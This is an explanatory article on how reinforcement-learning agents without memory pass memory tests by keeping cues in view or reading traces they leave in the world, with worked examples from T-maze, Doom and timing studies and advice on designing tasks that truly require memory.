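# How reinforcement-learning agents without memory solve memory tasks by keeping cues in view, and how to design tasks that prevent it

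## What makes a task require memory

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers design some tasks to test the agent's memory. In these tasks, a piece of information, the cue, appears early on, and the right action much later depends on it. The designer intends that only an agent that carries information forward can solve the task. A long delay does not guarantee this, because an agent that stores nothing can still do well if it can arrange to see the cue when it has to act.

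### Observations and policies

At each step t, the agent receives an observation o_t, such as a camera image, and chooses an action a_t. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that may be negative. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the agent's score is its total reward per episode, averaged over many episodes. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The notation π(a | ...) means the probability of choosing action a given the information after the bar.

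An agent receives observations of the environment's state, which is everything that bears on what happens next. In noughts and crosses, one look at the board gives a player the whole state. But the camera image of a robot in a corridor of closed doors leaves out things that matter for what the robot should do. This is called partial observability, which means that one observation does not reveal everything that matters for the right action. The usual mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of a set of states, the probability p(s' | s, a) of moving from state s to s' under action a, the probability q(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s, and an expected reward for each pair of state and action.

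A reactive agent, which many papers call memoryless, chooses on the strength of the current observation alone:

π(a | o_t)

At the other extreme stands an agent that may use everything up to now:

π(a | o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, ..., o_t)

In a POMDP, the best policy in general depends on the history, as van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) explain in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*. The history includes the agent's own actions because its last action can be as informative about its current state as any observation.

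Definitions of a reactive agent differ on whether its policy may depend on the time step. Van Zuijlen and Antunes let their memoryless policies differ from one step to the next. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan rule this out in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), because following such a policy requires remembering how much time has passed. The stricter definition is better for judging memory tests, since a step counter is already a small record of the past.

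Few practical agents store the full history, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. Most keep something smaller, and Murphy's *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques* sorts agents by what they keep. Some keep a fixed window of recent observations, such as a short stack of frames or the often much longer attention window of a transformer. A recurrent network instead keeps a summary m_t, which it computes at each step from the previous summary and the new observation. The design itself does not limit how far back the information in the summary can come from.

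The boundary between reactive agents and agents with memory is slightly unclear when the memory is very short. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, counts the well-known Atari-playing agents as reactive, although they receive the four most recent screen frames at every step. This is reasonable if the four frames together count as one observation. Such an agent can tell which way a ball is moving but has no access to what was on the screen five frames ago. Window length is also hard to choose. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a window longer than the task needs multiplies the number of situations the agent must learn about, while one that is too short leaves the agent no better able to tell situations apart.

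### The T-maze

The classic memory task is a corridor that ends in a fork. Sorokin, Buzun and colleagues (2022), in *Explain My Surprise*, used a noisy version of this T-maze to try out a method for training long-term memory. The agent starts at the foot of the corridor, next to a hint that marks the left or the right arm, and it can only move forward. At every step it receives three numbers:

- the hint, which is +1 or −1 at the first step and 0 ever after
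- an indicator that switches to 1 when the agent reaches the junction
- a random +1 or −1 that carries no information

The agent receives a reward only at the end, with +4 for the correct turn and −3 for the wrong one. In the shorter version, the corridor's length varies from 100 to 109 steps between episodes.

When a reactive agent reaches the junction, the hint reads 0 and the indicator reads 1, whichever arm the hint marked at the start. If the agent turns left with probability p and the two hints are equally common, it earns 4p − 3(1 − p) on average when left is correct and 4(1 − p) − 3p when right is correct. The two add up to 1, so the overall average is +0.5 for any p. Always turning left, tossing a coin and following the noise all earn this same average. An agent that remembers the hint earns +4.

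More generally, an agent that turns correctly in a fraction c of episodes scores 7c − 3, so an agent that turns correctly 90% of the time would score +3.3. An agent that acts competently but guesses the cue has c = 0.5 and scores +0.5, which is the chance level for this task.

The agent has to remember only a single bit, but it must do so until the end of the corridor. In a corridor of length L, the hint is then L steps back, so a plain window must hold L + 1 observations to include it. A window of 110 observations is long enough for every corridor in the shorter version of the task. A stack of four frames is too short for any of them, so an agent that relies on such a stack scores +0.5, the same as any reactive agent.

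A recurrent network could in principle hold the bit over any distance, but it has to learn to do so during training. When Sorokin and colleagues lengthened the corridor to between 1,000 and 1,009 steps, they tried two recurrent designs, and no agent of either design learned the task, even when the learning signal ran back through 1,000 steps. Their own method succeeded at that length and with corridors of 20,000 steps. A score near +0.5 is therefore equally consistent with an agent that has no memory and with one that has ample memory capacity but never learned to use it.

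### Ambiguous observations and how an agent can avoid them

At the junction, the agent faces an ambiguous observation, meaning one that can occur under different cues and calls for a different action under each. Observations along the corridor are also the same under either cue, but this does no harm because moving forward is right in both cases. McCallum, following earlier work by Whitehead, calls the general phenomenon perceptual aliasing, in which several states of the world produce the same percept. A reactive agent fails when the aliased states need different actions. The hidden difference could also be a location, as when two corridors look alike and only one leads to the exit, and the reasoning below still applies.

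In the T-maze, the agent sees the hint once and cannot choose to see it again. It then walks forward and must pass through the junction to reach the reward. In most tasks with a camera, however, the agent can turn, go back, or stand somewhere else, so it partly chooses its own observations.

A small change to the maze removes the need for memory. Suppose the hint stays on the back wall, large enough to read from the far end, and the agent can walk backwards. It can then keep the hint in view all the way down the corridor, so when the junction indicator comes on, both are in the same observation. A fixed rule (keep facing the hint, and at the junction take the arm it marks) earns +4 every time. The cue still appears at the first step and the decision still comes 100 steps later, but the agent doesn't have to remember anything in between. Sorokin and colleagues found this in their other task,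 set in the video game Doom, where a reactive agent learned to keep the cue in sight.

A given score requires memory only if every behaviour that reaches it passes through ambiguous observations. If some behaviour reaches the score without encountering one, then a single action works for each observation it does encounter, whatever the cue was. A table pairing each of these observations with its action is a reactive policy that reaches the score without memory.

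The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Every behaviour that scores +0.5 in the original T-maze passes through the ambiguous junction, but an agent can reach that score without memory by guessing. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a task requires memory without naming a score. Let V_R be the best score that any reactive policy can reach, and V_H the best score with the full history available. Memory is required for exactly the scores above V_R and up to V_H. In the original maze, V_R is +0.5 and V_H is +4. In the version with the backward-walking agent, both are +4, so memory cannot improve the best score.

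A task requires memory only if every successful behaviour runs through an ambiguous observation. Designers tend to check this only for the one natural behaviour they have in mind. But a single odd behaviour that avoids ambiguity is enough to let an agent without memory succeed, and a learning algorithm does not favour natural behaviour over odd behaviour that earns the same reward.

Researchers have deliberately sought such behaviour. McCallum describes an early method of Whitehead's, the Lion algorithm, which detects states that give inconsistent reward and lowers their value so far that the agent never returns to them. It works only if the world is deterministic and some path to the goal avoids all aliased states.

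Crook (2006), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, gave reactive agents extra actions that changed their view of the task, an approach known as active perception. Crook found that the agents could then learn good-enough policies on tasks that previously had no good-enough reactive policy, and that they did so more reliably than two methods built to cope with hidden state, including the Lion algorithm. Crook wanted agents that cope without memory, but the result suggests that a task meant to measure memory may fail to do so if the agent can control its viewpoint.

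### How far a reactive policy can fall short

Two results from POMDP theory bear on what a tester can establish. The first is that the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than a policy with memory, which Singh and colleagues proved with a toy problem. Their environment has two states that look identical to the agent and two actions, A and B. In one state, B gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while A gives −R and leaves the agent where it is. In the other state, the roles of A and B are swapped. The score is a discounted sum of rewards, in which a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, the totals are as follows.

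| Policy | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action (best case) | R once, then −R forever | −8R |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Alternate A and B (worst case) | −R once, then R forever | +8R |
| See the true state | R forever | +10R |

No reactive policy can guarantee a return above 0, which is what choosing actions by coin toss achieves. The alternating policy needs to remember only its last action, and even with an unlucky start its return is 8R higher. The gap can be any size because it scales with R, which can be any size.

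The coin-tosser's lead over the agent that always does the same thing shows that randomness can partly substitute for memory, but how much it helps depends on the task. It gains nothing in the T-maze, and McCallum observes that where many states are aliased, a randomising policy degenerates into a random walk. A policy without randomness can do even worse. In an example from Kaelbling's 1996 survey, an agent is trying to get to a printer, and every deterministic reactive policy takes an infinite number of steps on average.

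The gap can be arbitrarily large because the rewards can be, and larger rewards would widen the gap in the T-maze too. The result rules out a general guarantee that reactive policies do tolerably well, but it doesn't show how they do on any particular task, and results there are mixed. Fox remarks that in many real cases a reactive policy is optimal or nearly so. Cohen and Parmentier, in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022), computed the best memoryless policies for a collection of POMDPs and were surprised to find them within 20% of the optimum on 60% of the instances. A task can therefore be partially observable, even heavily so, and still require very little memory.

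The other result is that finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard, which Littman proved in 1994. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) restates his result for deterministic policies and extends the hardness to policies that randomise. Roughly, NP-hardness means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every policy is infeasible even for small tasks. With 4 actions and 100 possible observations, there are 4^100 deterministic reactive policies, or about 10^60. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) shows that no efficient method can guarantee even a close approximation to the best policy unless P = NP, in which case every problem in NP could be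 solved efficiently.

Van Zuijlen and Antunes explain why gradual improvement does not solve the problem either. When the agent sees the full state, an algorithm can improve the choice at every step of the episode at once. Under partial observability, changing the agent's choice at one step affects both which states are likely to have produced later observations and how much earlier choices are worth. Their algorithm therefore improves one step at a time. It never makes the policy worse, but it may stop at a policy that is not the best, even though no single change can improve it.

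The designer of a memory task usually knows V_H, having built the solution in, but not V_R. For a task with camera images, the designer can't expect to compute V_R exactly, but can train reactive agents and see what scores they reach. If one of them reaches a given score, that score does not require memory. If they all fail, there may still be a successful reactive policy that training did not find.

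## How a reactive agent keeps the cue in view: the two-colour Doom task

### The original task

Beeching, Wolf and colleagues introduced the two-colour Doom task in *Deep Reinforcement Learning on a Budget* (2019). It is one of four tasks designed to test exploration and reasoning in a 3D world while letting agents train in under a day on mid-range hardware. They built all four on ViZDoom, a research platform that runs the video game Doom as a fast simulator, and judged the two-colour task potentially the hardest.

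The agent moves through a small maze of red and green items with a large column at its centre. The column is red in some episodes and green in others, and the agent should collect only the items that match it. The agent starts with 100 points of health and loses some at every step (in Sorokin and colleagues' version, because acid fills the room). A matching item adds 25 points, a wrong one takes away 25, and the episode ends when health runs out. The agent receives a first-person camera image at each step, and its actions include walking forward or backward and turning left or right.

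The two groups report different rewards. In the original, a matching item adds 0.1 and each step subtracts 0.01, while a wrong item lowers the agent's health but not its reward. Sorokin and colleagues give +1 for a matching item, −1 for a wrong one and +0.02 for each step the agent survives. The calculations below use their values.

The column's colour is the cue. Beeching and colleagues expected an agent to explore until it found the column and then remember its colour for the rest of the episode. Their agent, which had a recurrent layer, did well in mazes with few walls. In mazes it had not seen in training, it survived for an average of 1,941 steps with 10% of the walls left, and 1,128 steps at the hardest of the four settings they tried.

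They also looked inside a trained agent. In one episode, the recurrent layer's state changed sharply at step 21, when the column first came into view. Across 100 episodes, they found three groups of states, which they matched to searching for the column, collecting red items and collecting green items. They took this as an example of an agent that had learned to explore, reason and store information.

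That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The state of a recurrent layer depends on the current image as well as the past, so an agent that kept the column in view could show the same jump at step 21 and the same split by colour. Training a second agent without the recurrent layer would have helped to tell the two cases apart, but Beeching and colleagues don't report doing so.

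### How an agent can learn to watch the column

In preliminary experiments, Sorokin and colleagues found that a reactive agent can learn to keep the column in sight at all times, even in a room full of walls that block the view from many angles. They report this in one sentence and do not analyse the behaviour, so the following explanation of how it could arise is based on the rules of the task and on how reward training generally works.

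Suppose a green item is straight ahead of the agent. If the column is out of frame, the image looks the same whether the column is red or green, so the observation is ambiguous. If the column is in frame, the agent can choose correctly from that one image, by walking on if the two colours match and steering around the item if they don't.

Many learning algorithms, including the one Beeching and colleagues used, train a policy together with a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The algorithm makes an action more likely in similar situations if the action turns out better than the value estimate predicted, and less likely if it turns out worse. In a reactive agent, both the policy and the value estimate depend only on the current image.

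At first the agent moves roughly at random and collects some items with the column in view and some without. Training could then proceed as follows.

1. Items collected without the column in view pay +1 and −1 equally often, so the agent learns no useful preference between the colours. With the column in view, a match always pays +1 and a mismatch always pays −1, so the agent learns to approach matching items.
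2. More reward now follows images that contain the column, and their estimated value rises.
3. Turning away from the column takes the agent from a high-value image to a low-value one. This counts as a bad outcome, so the agent does it less often. Turning back towards the column becomes more common for the same reason.
4. The agent spends more time with the column in view and gets more practice at matching colours. This makes the view more valuable still.

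The reward for collecting items is enough on its own to train the agent to look at the column, because the agent earns that reward more reliably when the column is in view.

The agent doesn't have to see the column from the start either. When the column is out of view, the agent should search for it, whatever its colour. A complete reactive rule could be to search when the column is out of view, approach a matching item when it and the column are both in view, and otherwise move to bring more items into view without losing sight of the column. The agent then never has to choose between colours without seeing the column.

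The layout of the room helps the agent keep the column in view. An agent walking straight towards an item keeps the column in frame as long as the angle between the two is less than half the camera's field of view. From the edge of the room, an agent facing the centre can collect the items that lie roughly between itself and the column. It can then walk backwards and start again, although it may bump into unseen items behind it. Beeching and colleagues chose a wide image to give the agent more information per observation, but the wider field of view also makes the column easier to keep in frame.

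The walls block many lines of sight, but the agent needs only some positions from which it can see both the column and enough items. More walls leave fewer such positions and probably slow the agent down, but the strategy of keeping the column in view fails only when the remaining positions no longer provide enough items for the agent to survive.

### What the strategy earns

Suppose the agent has the column in view for a share p of the items it collects and guesses the colour for the rest. An item collected with the column in view earns +1. A guess earns ½(+1) + ½(−1) = 0 on average. The expected reward per item is therefore

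p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

An agent that remembers the column's colour earns 1 per item, and an agent that always guesses earns 0. A reactive agent that has the column in view for nine out of ten pickups earns 0.9 per item.

The agent also has some control over p, because it can leave items alone while the column is out of view. If it always does so, p is 1 and it earns as much per item as the agent with memory, but it may collect fewer items. If an agent with memory collects 60 items in an episode and the reactive agent can reach only 40 with the column in view, they earn 60 and 40 points from items. Memory is then worth only 20 points in that room, though the designers meant it to make the difference between success and failure.

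If agents are scored on survival, the difference can disappear. *Recurrent Action Transformer with Memory* (Cherepanov, Staroverov and colleagues, 2023), which adapted the task for learning from recorded episodes, gives the health loss as 10/32 of a point per step, so one matching item offsets the loss from 80 steps. Suppose an agent picks up an item every 20 steps, or four every 80 steps. Its average change in health over those 80 steps is 4 × 25 × p − 25, or 100p − 25.

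| Share of pickups with the column in view (p) | Pickups of the right colour | Reward per item | Average health change over 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −25 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.5 | +25 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.9 | +65 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | +75 |

This agent breaks even when it has the column in view for a quarter of its pickups. If p is 0.5, it will usually last the whole episode, as an agent with perfect memory would, and a tester who looked only at survival time could hardly tell them apart. With the faster loss of one point per step that Beeching and colleagues describe, the same agent would need p to be above 0.8. A reactive agent that always keeps the column in sight would also meet that requirement, provided it still found an item every 20 steps.

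### The repaired task

Sorokin and colleagues then built a version in which the column disappears after step 45. An episode lasts at most 1,050 steps, so the cue is available for about 4% of a full episode. They also removed many of the walls and gave the agent no information about its health or past rewards.

The strategy fails after step 45 because the column disappears and the agent can no longer see it from any position. If a reactive agent collected items at an even rate over a full episode, p could be at most 45/1,050, or about 0.04. In the example above, an agent with a p that low would lose health almost as fast as one that guessed every time, and would run out long before step 1,050.

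Sorokin and colleagues say that removing walls made navigation simpler. It cannot have helped to block the strategy, since a more open room makes the column easier to watch, but it probably made the new version fairer. An agent must now find the column within 45 steps or do without the cue for the whole episode, and in the episode that Beeching and colleagues analysed, the agent first saw it after 21 steps. In a room with many walls, even a perfect agent might sometimes fail to see the column in time and so have nothing to remember.

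Sorokin and colleagues explain that they withheld health and rewards because these reveal the same information as the column's colour. A reward of +1 after a green item shows that green is the right colour, but an agent can use this only if it connects the reward with the item it has just collected and remembers the result until it reaches the next one. A reactive agent cannot do this because the reward is no longer in its observation by then, and an agent that still remembers the column does not need the reward.

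Visible rewards would therefore mainly help an agent with a short memory. It could guess once, see whether it was rewarded, and choose accordingly at the next item. With 20 steps between items, a memory of slightly more than 20 steps would be enough for the whole episode, however long ago the column disappeared. A designer might then wrongly conclude that the agent had remembered the cue for 1,000 steps.

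A visible health score is a little different because it persists from step to step, so even a reactive agent could benefit from it. The agent could collect red items whenever its health is above 60 and green items whenever it is below. If red is the right colour, its health stays high and it keeps collecting red. If green is right, its health falls below 60, green items bring it back up, and it stays around 60 for the rest of the episode. With the slower health loss and an item every 20 steps, this agent would survive under either colour without looking at the column.

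Withholding health and rewards still leaves an agent with a short memory one thing to go on. It can remember the colour of the last item it collected and collect that colour again. Cherepanov and colleagues call this policy "extremely unstable", because the agent sometimes picks up a wrong item by mistake and then continues with the wrong colour. If it makes such a mistake with probability e at each pickup, the probability that it is still on the right colour after n pickups is

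½ (1 + (1 − 2e)^n)

With a mistake rate of 2%, this falls to about 56% after 50 pickups, which is little better than guessing. If the agent could see its rewards, it would notice a mistake at once and switch back. Remembering several pickups would also help, since the agent could follow the colour it had picked up most often and ignore a single mistake.

### Results on the repaired task

Sorokin and colleagues compared several kinds of agent on the new version, averaging each agent's results over three runs. They tested a transformer with two attention spans, meaning the number of recent steps it can consult, and two recurrent agents. One recurrent agent used a standard layer called an LSTM, and the other, AMRL, used a variant designed for noisy observations. For the recurrent agents, the training length in the table is the number of steps back that the learning signal travels.

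| Agent | Steps available for attention or training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention span of 8 | Learned no reasonable policy |
| Transformer | Attention span of 100 | Reliably survived all 1,050 steps |
| LSTM and AMRL agents | Training length of 8 or 128 | Survived no longer than a random agent |
| MemUP agents | Training length of 1, plus 3 selected later steps | Survived all 1,050 steps |

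MemUP, the method Sorokin and colleagues proposed, first finds steps at which the coming reward is hard to predict from the current observation. It then trains a recurrent memory to store the information that makes those rewards predictable. In the Doom task, the reward from an approaching pickup is hard to predict without seeing the column, because it may be +1 or −1 depending on the column's colour. The memory therefore learns to store that colour, even though each update processes only four observations from an episode.

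An agent then learns to act with this memory as an extra input. Its other inputs here were the current image and its previous action. MemUP worked with two learning algorithms, although the transformer with a span of 100 ended up performing slightly better. Sorokin and colleagues speculate that the MemUP memory stored mostly the colour, while the transformer also held somewhat better information about where things were.

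As in the long T-maze, the recurrent agents' failure is weak evidence about whether the task requires memory. Sorokin and colleagues note that a training length of 128 steps could be enough to remember either the column or earlier pickups, but the agents did not learn to use that information.

The longer transformer's success is harder to explain. The column is last visible at step 45, so from step 145 onwards none of the agent's last 100 images contains it. Yet the agent survived for another 900 steps. It may have inferred the colour from its recent pickups. At the slower rate of health loss, an agent needs a matching item every 80 steps on average to survive, so its last 100 images would usually include at least one pickup, and often several. The last 8 images would usually include none, which fits the shorter transformer's failure. Alternatively, the transformer may have retained the colour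 by reusing internal states from earlier steps, as some designs do. Sorokin and colleagues do not say which explanation is correct. If the first is right, an agent can survive a full episode without remembering the column.

The results would be much easier to interpret if they included a reactive agent, but Sorokin and colleagues give no score for one on either version of the task. They report that the reactive agent learned to keep the column in sight in the original version, but not how many items it collected, how long it survived or how close its performance came to that of an agent with memory. They also do not state how many walls the room had or whether that agent could see its health.

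For the repaired version, the best substitute for a reactive agent is the transformer with a span of 8, which can do everything a reactive agent can and can also use the seven earlier steps. The same design learned the task with a span of 100, so the short-span transformer's failure is decent evidence that the repair works. The evidence would be stronger if the short-span transformer had also played the original version and learned to watch the column there. Without that check, this agent might have missed a reactive strategy even where one existed.

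Scores on the two versions are also hard to compare, because Sorokin and colleagues changed the column and the walls together. An agent with memory might do worse on the new version because it loses the cue, or better because it gets around more easily, and the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, one would have to train the same agents in the more open room with the column left in place.

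## Other traces of the past that a reactive agent can read

When the column disappears from the Doom room, the agent can no longer see the cue. But it may have acted differently for each colour while the column was there, and the effects of those actions may still be visible. These effects are external memory, which is information about the past that the agent recovers by observing the world or its own position.

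Suppose a T-maze has a corridor with two lanes, and the agent can see which lane it is in. It steps into the left lane for a left hint and the right lane for a right hint, walks to the junction, and turns towards the side it is on. The hint disappeared 100 steps before the turn, but the agent still earns +4 every time by following a fixed rule without memory.

For this to work, the agent must act differently under different cues while it can still see them, and the resulting difference must last until the decision and show up in the observation at that point. In the original T-maze, the agent can only move forward along a single line, so its position is the same under either hint. Few tasks that give the agent a camera and a body restrict its movement this much.

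### Gaze

The clearest case is a timing task in *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents that look at a simulated screen and can only move their gaze. When the agent looks at a cross in the centre, a target appears elsewhere on the screen. A red flash follows, then a delay, then a yellow flash. The agent must then wait as long as the delay lasted before looking at the target, and it earns a reward if its wait matches the delay within a tolerance. The delay varies at random between trials, from 10 to 100 frames in steps of 10, or about 0.2 to 1.7 seconds.

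The cue here is the length of the delay, and no single image contains it, so the agent can't keep it in sight the way it could keep the column in sight in Doom. If its gaze stayed still, the screen would look the same after 30 frames as after 80.

Deverett and colleagues compared a recurrent agent with a feedforward one, which is reactive because it keeps nothing from one frame to the next. The recurrent agent learned the task almost perfectly and also coped with delays it had not been trained on. The feedforward agent learned the task more slowly and less accurately. Its waits varied more, and were too long for the shortest delays and too short for the longest. It also did worse on untrained delays, but its average wait still followed the delay closely.

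The recurrent agent kept its gaze near the centre between the flashes, then moved it steadily across to the target. Activity in its recurrent layer climbed until the yellow flash and then fell back to its starting level over the same length of time, like a counter running up and down. The feedforward agent moved its gaze along a fixed path across the screen after the red flash. At the yellow flash, it switched to another path, which led to the target.

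An agent can use its gaze as a clock because the image shifts as the gaze moves. If the agent moves its gaze one small step per frame, it can tell 40 frames from 70 by the target's position in the image. If we ignore the distance between the starting point and the target, a simple strategy would be to move the gaze outwards until the yellow flash and then bring it back at the same speed. After a delay of n frames, the gaze is n steps out, so it takes n frames to return.

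If the agent returned along the same path, it would have to move outwards from each position before the flash and inwards after it, but a reactive agent can't remember having seen the brief flash. Returning by a different route solves this, because the agent's gaze position then shows which half of the trial it is in. That would explain why the feedforward agent used two paths.

A clock of this kind gets less precise the longer it runs. The spread of the feedforward agent's waits grew roughly as the delay to the power 0.7. Independent errors at each step would give a power of 0.5, and errors proportional to the delay would give a power of 1. A tester who saw performance decline with longer delays might mistake this for forgetting, even though the agent has no memory.

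Whether an agent finds the strategy also depends on how it is trained. When Deverett and colleagues shortened the stretches of experience used for each policy and value update from 100 steps to 10, the feedforward agent did much worse, while the recurrent agent was largely unaffected.

Deverett and colleagues call the strategy "autostigmergy". The name comes from stigmergy, in which social insects coordinate by responding to changes that other insects have made to their surroundings. Here the agent responds to the results of its own earlier actions. Deverett and colleagues compare the strategy to an experiment in which rats learned to time an interval by performing a fixed routine of movements that filled it.

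Later work on timing suggests that the strategy doesn't work easily in every task. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) sets its tasks in a simulated kitchen of at most 5 by 3 cells. In one task, an oven runs for either a short or a long time, and the agent must then take the soup to the counter that stands for that duration. The agent can see its own position, so it could in principle use its steps as a clock. An agent without recurrence learned to deliver soup in every run but learned to tell the durations apart in only 8.3% of them. Recurrent agents with at least 125 units learned to tell them apart in 75% to 100% of the runs in which they learned to deliver soup. One possible reason is that the agent has to come to the oven to collect the soup, however long it took to cook, which would remove most of the differences in position built up during the wait.

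Pednekar and colleagues attribute the feedforward agent's earlier success to temporal-difference learning, a method of updating value estimates. That may help explain how the agent learned its gaze paths. But a trained feedforward network always gives the same output for the same image, so during a trial its information about elapsed time had to come from the image.

In another of their tasks, the oven takes a fixed time to cook the soup, and the agent can remove it at any point after that. The agent without recurrence kept trying to remove the soup from the moment the oven came on. This works because failed attempts carry no penalty and the agent finds out that the soup is ready when it comes out. The paper's results section describes this as a lack of time-keeping, which fits the behaviour better than the discussion's term, "embodied" timing, meaning the use of a fixed sequence of actions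 to track time.

A recurrent agent can keep time without any such help. Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained one to mark every fourth frame of a video. Its actions had no effect on the picture, so it couldn't use the picture to keep count. When they replaced the video with a blank one, it still earned the maximum reward. A reactive agent would have seen the same image at every step, so it couldn't have picked out every fourth frame.

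### Marks on the world

A gaze position lasts only as long as the agent maintains it, but a mark on the world can remain while the agent does something else. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize such marks as artifacts, which they define as observations that guarantee some other observation occurred earlier. Their example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page to keep her place. When she later sees the folded page, she knows she saw it unfolded before.

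Their reduction theorem says that an artifact makes part of the history redundant. Take a history of m observations that includes both an artifact and the earlier observation it guarantees. If we delete the earlier observation, the remaining m − 1 observations, together with the actions, still predict the next observation just as well as before:

I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H′)

H is the full history, H′ is the shortened one, and I is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another. The proof is that we can infer the missing observation from the artifact, so deleting that observation loses no information. This assumes that the artifact also determines when the observation occurred, which the definition doesn't clearly require.

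Most artifacts don help an agent cheat on a memory task. In a T-maze, seeing the junction guarantees that the agent has been in the corridor, but this is true whichever arm the hint marked. The agent needs an observation at the junction that depends on the hint. That observation doesn't have to provide the certainty that the definition requires, since a mark that agrees with the hint 90% of the time would still lift the agent far above chance.

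Martin and colleagues also ran experiments in which reactive agents had to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell had its own random speckle pattern. The agent saw an image of the nine cells around it, but not the walls, the goal or a marker of its own position. The simplest agents estimated each action's value as a weighted sum of pixels, and Martin and colleagues varied the number of weights by changing how much of the image they saw. An agent with 16 weights per action saw a patch of 4 × 4 pixels, and one with 576 saw the full 24 × 24 image.

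The agent earned 1 point each time it reached the goal and then went back to the start. The table shows the average total reward over 30 runs in three conditions: with no path, with the shortest path to the goal drawn on the floor, and with a fading trail that the agent left as it moved.

| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path drawn | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
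| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path in view, the 16-weight agent earned more than three times as much reward as a 64-weight agent without a path. The smaller agent could learn a simple rule based on the path instead of what to do at each of 169 speckle patterns.

However, the experimenters drew this path, so it does not record anything the agent did. Landmarks also raised the average reward, and so did a randomly drawn path for agents with at least 64 weights. Some of the benefit may come from having something distinctive to look at.

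The fading trail is more relevant here because the agent made it. At each step, the environment drew a few new pixels of trail and removed others at random. With the published settings, each trail pixel has about a 0.7% chance of disappearing at each step, so about half of a trail is left after 100 steps. Nothing in the reward encouraged the agent to leave or use a trail, but average reward was higher with the trail at every size, by 4% to 36%.

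This effect is much smaller than that of the drawn path, and the evidence for it is less convincing. Martin and colleagues count it as externalised memory because the 256-weight agent with a trail did significantly better than the 400-weight agent without one. But the 256-weight agent also had a higher average than the 400-weight agent when neither had a trail, so the difference can't all be due to the trail.

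These experiments measure how many weights an agent needs to learn a good policy, not how well it recalls information within an episode. The goal stayed in the same place, there was no cue to remember, and reactive agents with enough weights did well without any path. The results show that agents can benefit from visible traces, including their own, without any special incentive, but they don't show a reactive agent using a trail to pass a memory task.

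But it is easy to imagine how one could. Suppose the floor of the Doom room kept footprints that faded at the same rate. While the column was visible, the agent could walk up and down along one wall if the column was red and along the opposite wall if it was green. The position of the footprints would indicate the colour for about the next hundred steps, and the agent could refresh them by walking over them again.

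### Memory bits and status displays

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling let agents leave traces deliberately by adding memory bits to the environment. The agent could set or clear these bits with special actions, and every observation included them. The policy that chose the actions was still reactive.

In one of their test problems, a cart loads at one end of a track and unloads at the other. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so the track in between looks the same in both directions. A single bit that the agent can read and change solves this. The agent sets the bit at the unloading end and drives right while it is set. At the loading end, it clears the bit and drives left. In a version with five locations, most training runs found the best solution, which takes 9 steps.

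With enough bits, the best reactive policy performs as well as the best policy with memory. To distinguish k cues, an agent needs log₂ k bits, rounded up. One bit is therefore enough for the T-maze or the two-colour Doom task, and two for a task with four options.

Anything the agent can change and later see can serve as a memory bit, such as a door it can leave open or an object it can carry. The cart needs an extra bit only because its load is hidden. If the load were visible, it would serve as the bit, since loading sets it and unloading clears it.

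Status displays are especially convenient because they are always in view. In a shooting game with an ammunition counter, an agent that starts with 50 rounds could fire once if it sees a red cue while the counter reads 50, and hold its fire if the cue is green. As long as it doesn't fire again, the counter will read 49 if the cue was red and 50 if it was green. Unlike the health score in the Doom task, the ammunition counter has no connection with the cue until the agent creates one.

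### Body position

Researchers have used the "road sign" problem to study how robots with memory might evolve. A robot drives up the corridor of a T-maze and passes a signal on its left or right. At the junction, it must turn towards the side where the signal was. Earlier work had shown that this doesn't require memory, as Carvalho and Nolfi (2016) point out in *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*. The robot can move towards the signal while it is visible and then follow the nearest wall round the corner into the correct arm. To follow the correct wall, it only needs to detect which one is closer with its distance sensors.

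Carvalho and Nolfi therefore tried a harder version, a double T-maze with two junctions in a row and four possible destinations. Two green signals in the first corridor showed which way to turn at each junction. The length of the corridors and the robot's starting position and direction varied between trials. They evolved neural-network controllers in simulation by repeatedly mutating them and keeping the better ones. The best reactive robot reached the correct destination in 71.7% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing at both junctions. The best robots with internal states reached it in 92.8% of trials without recurrent connections between their internal neurons and 96.3% with them.

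The reactive robot stored the signals in its sideways position in the corridor, and its position before the first junction determined both turns. If both signals were on the right, it ended up at the far right, turned right, and came out on the right-hand side of the second corridor, where it turned right again. If the first signal was on the right and the second on the left, it ended up near the middle. It still turned right at the first junction, but it came out on the left-hand side of the second corridor, where it turned left.

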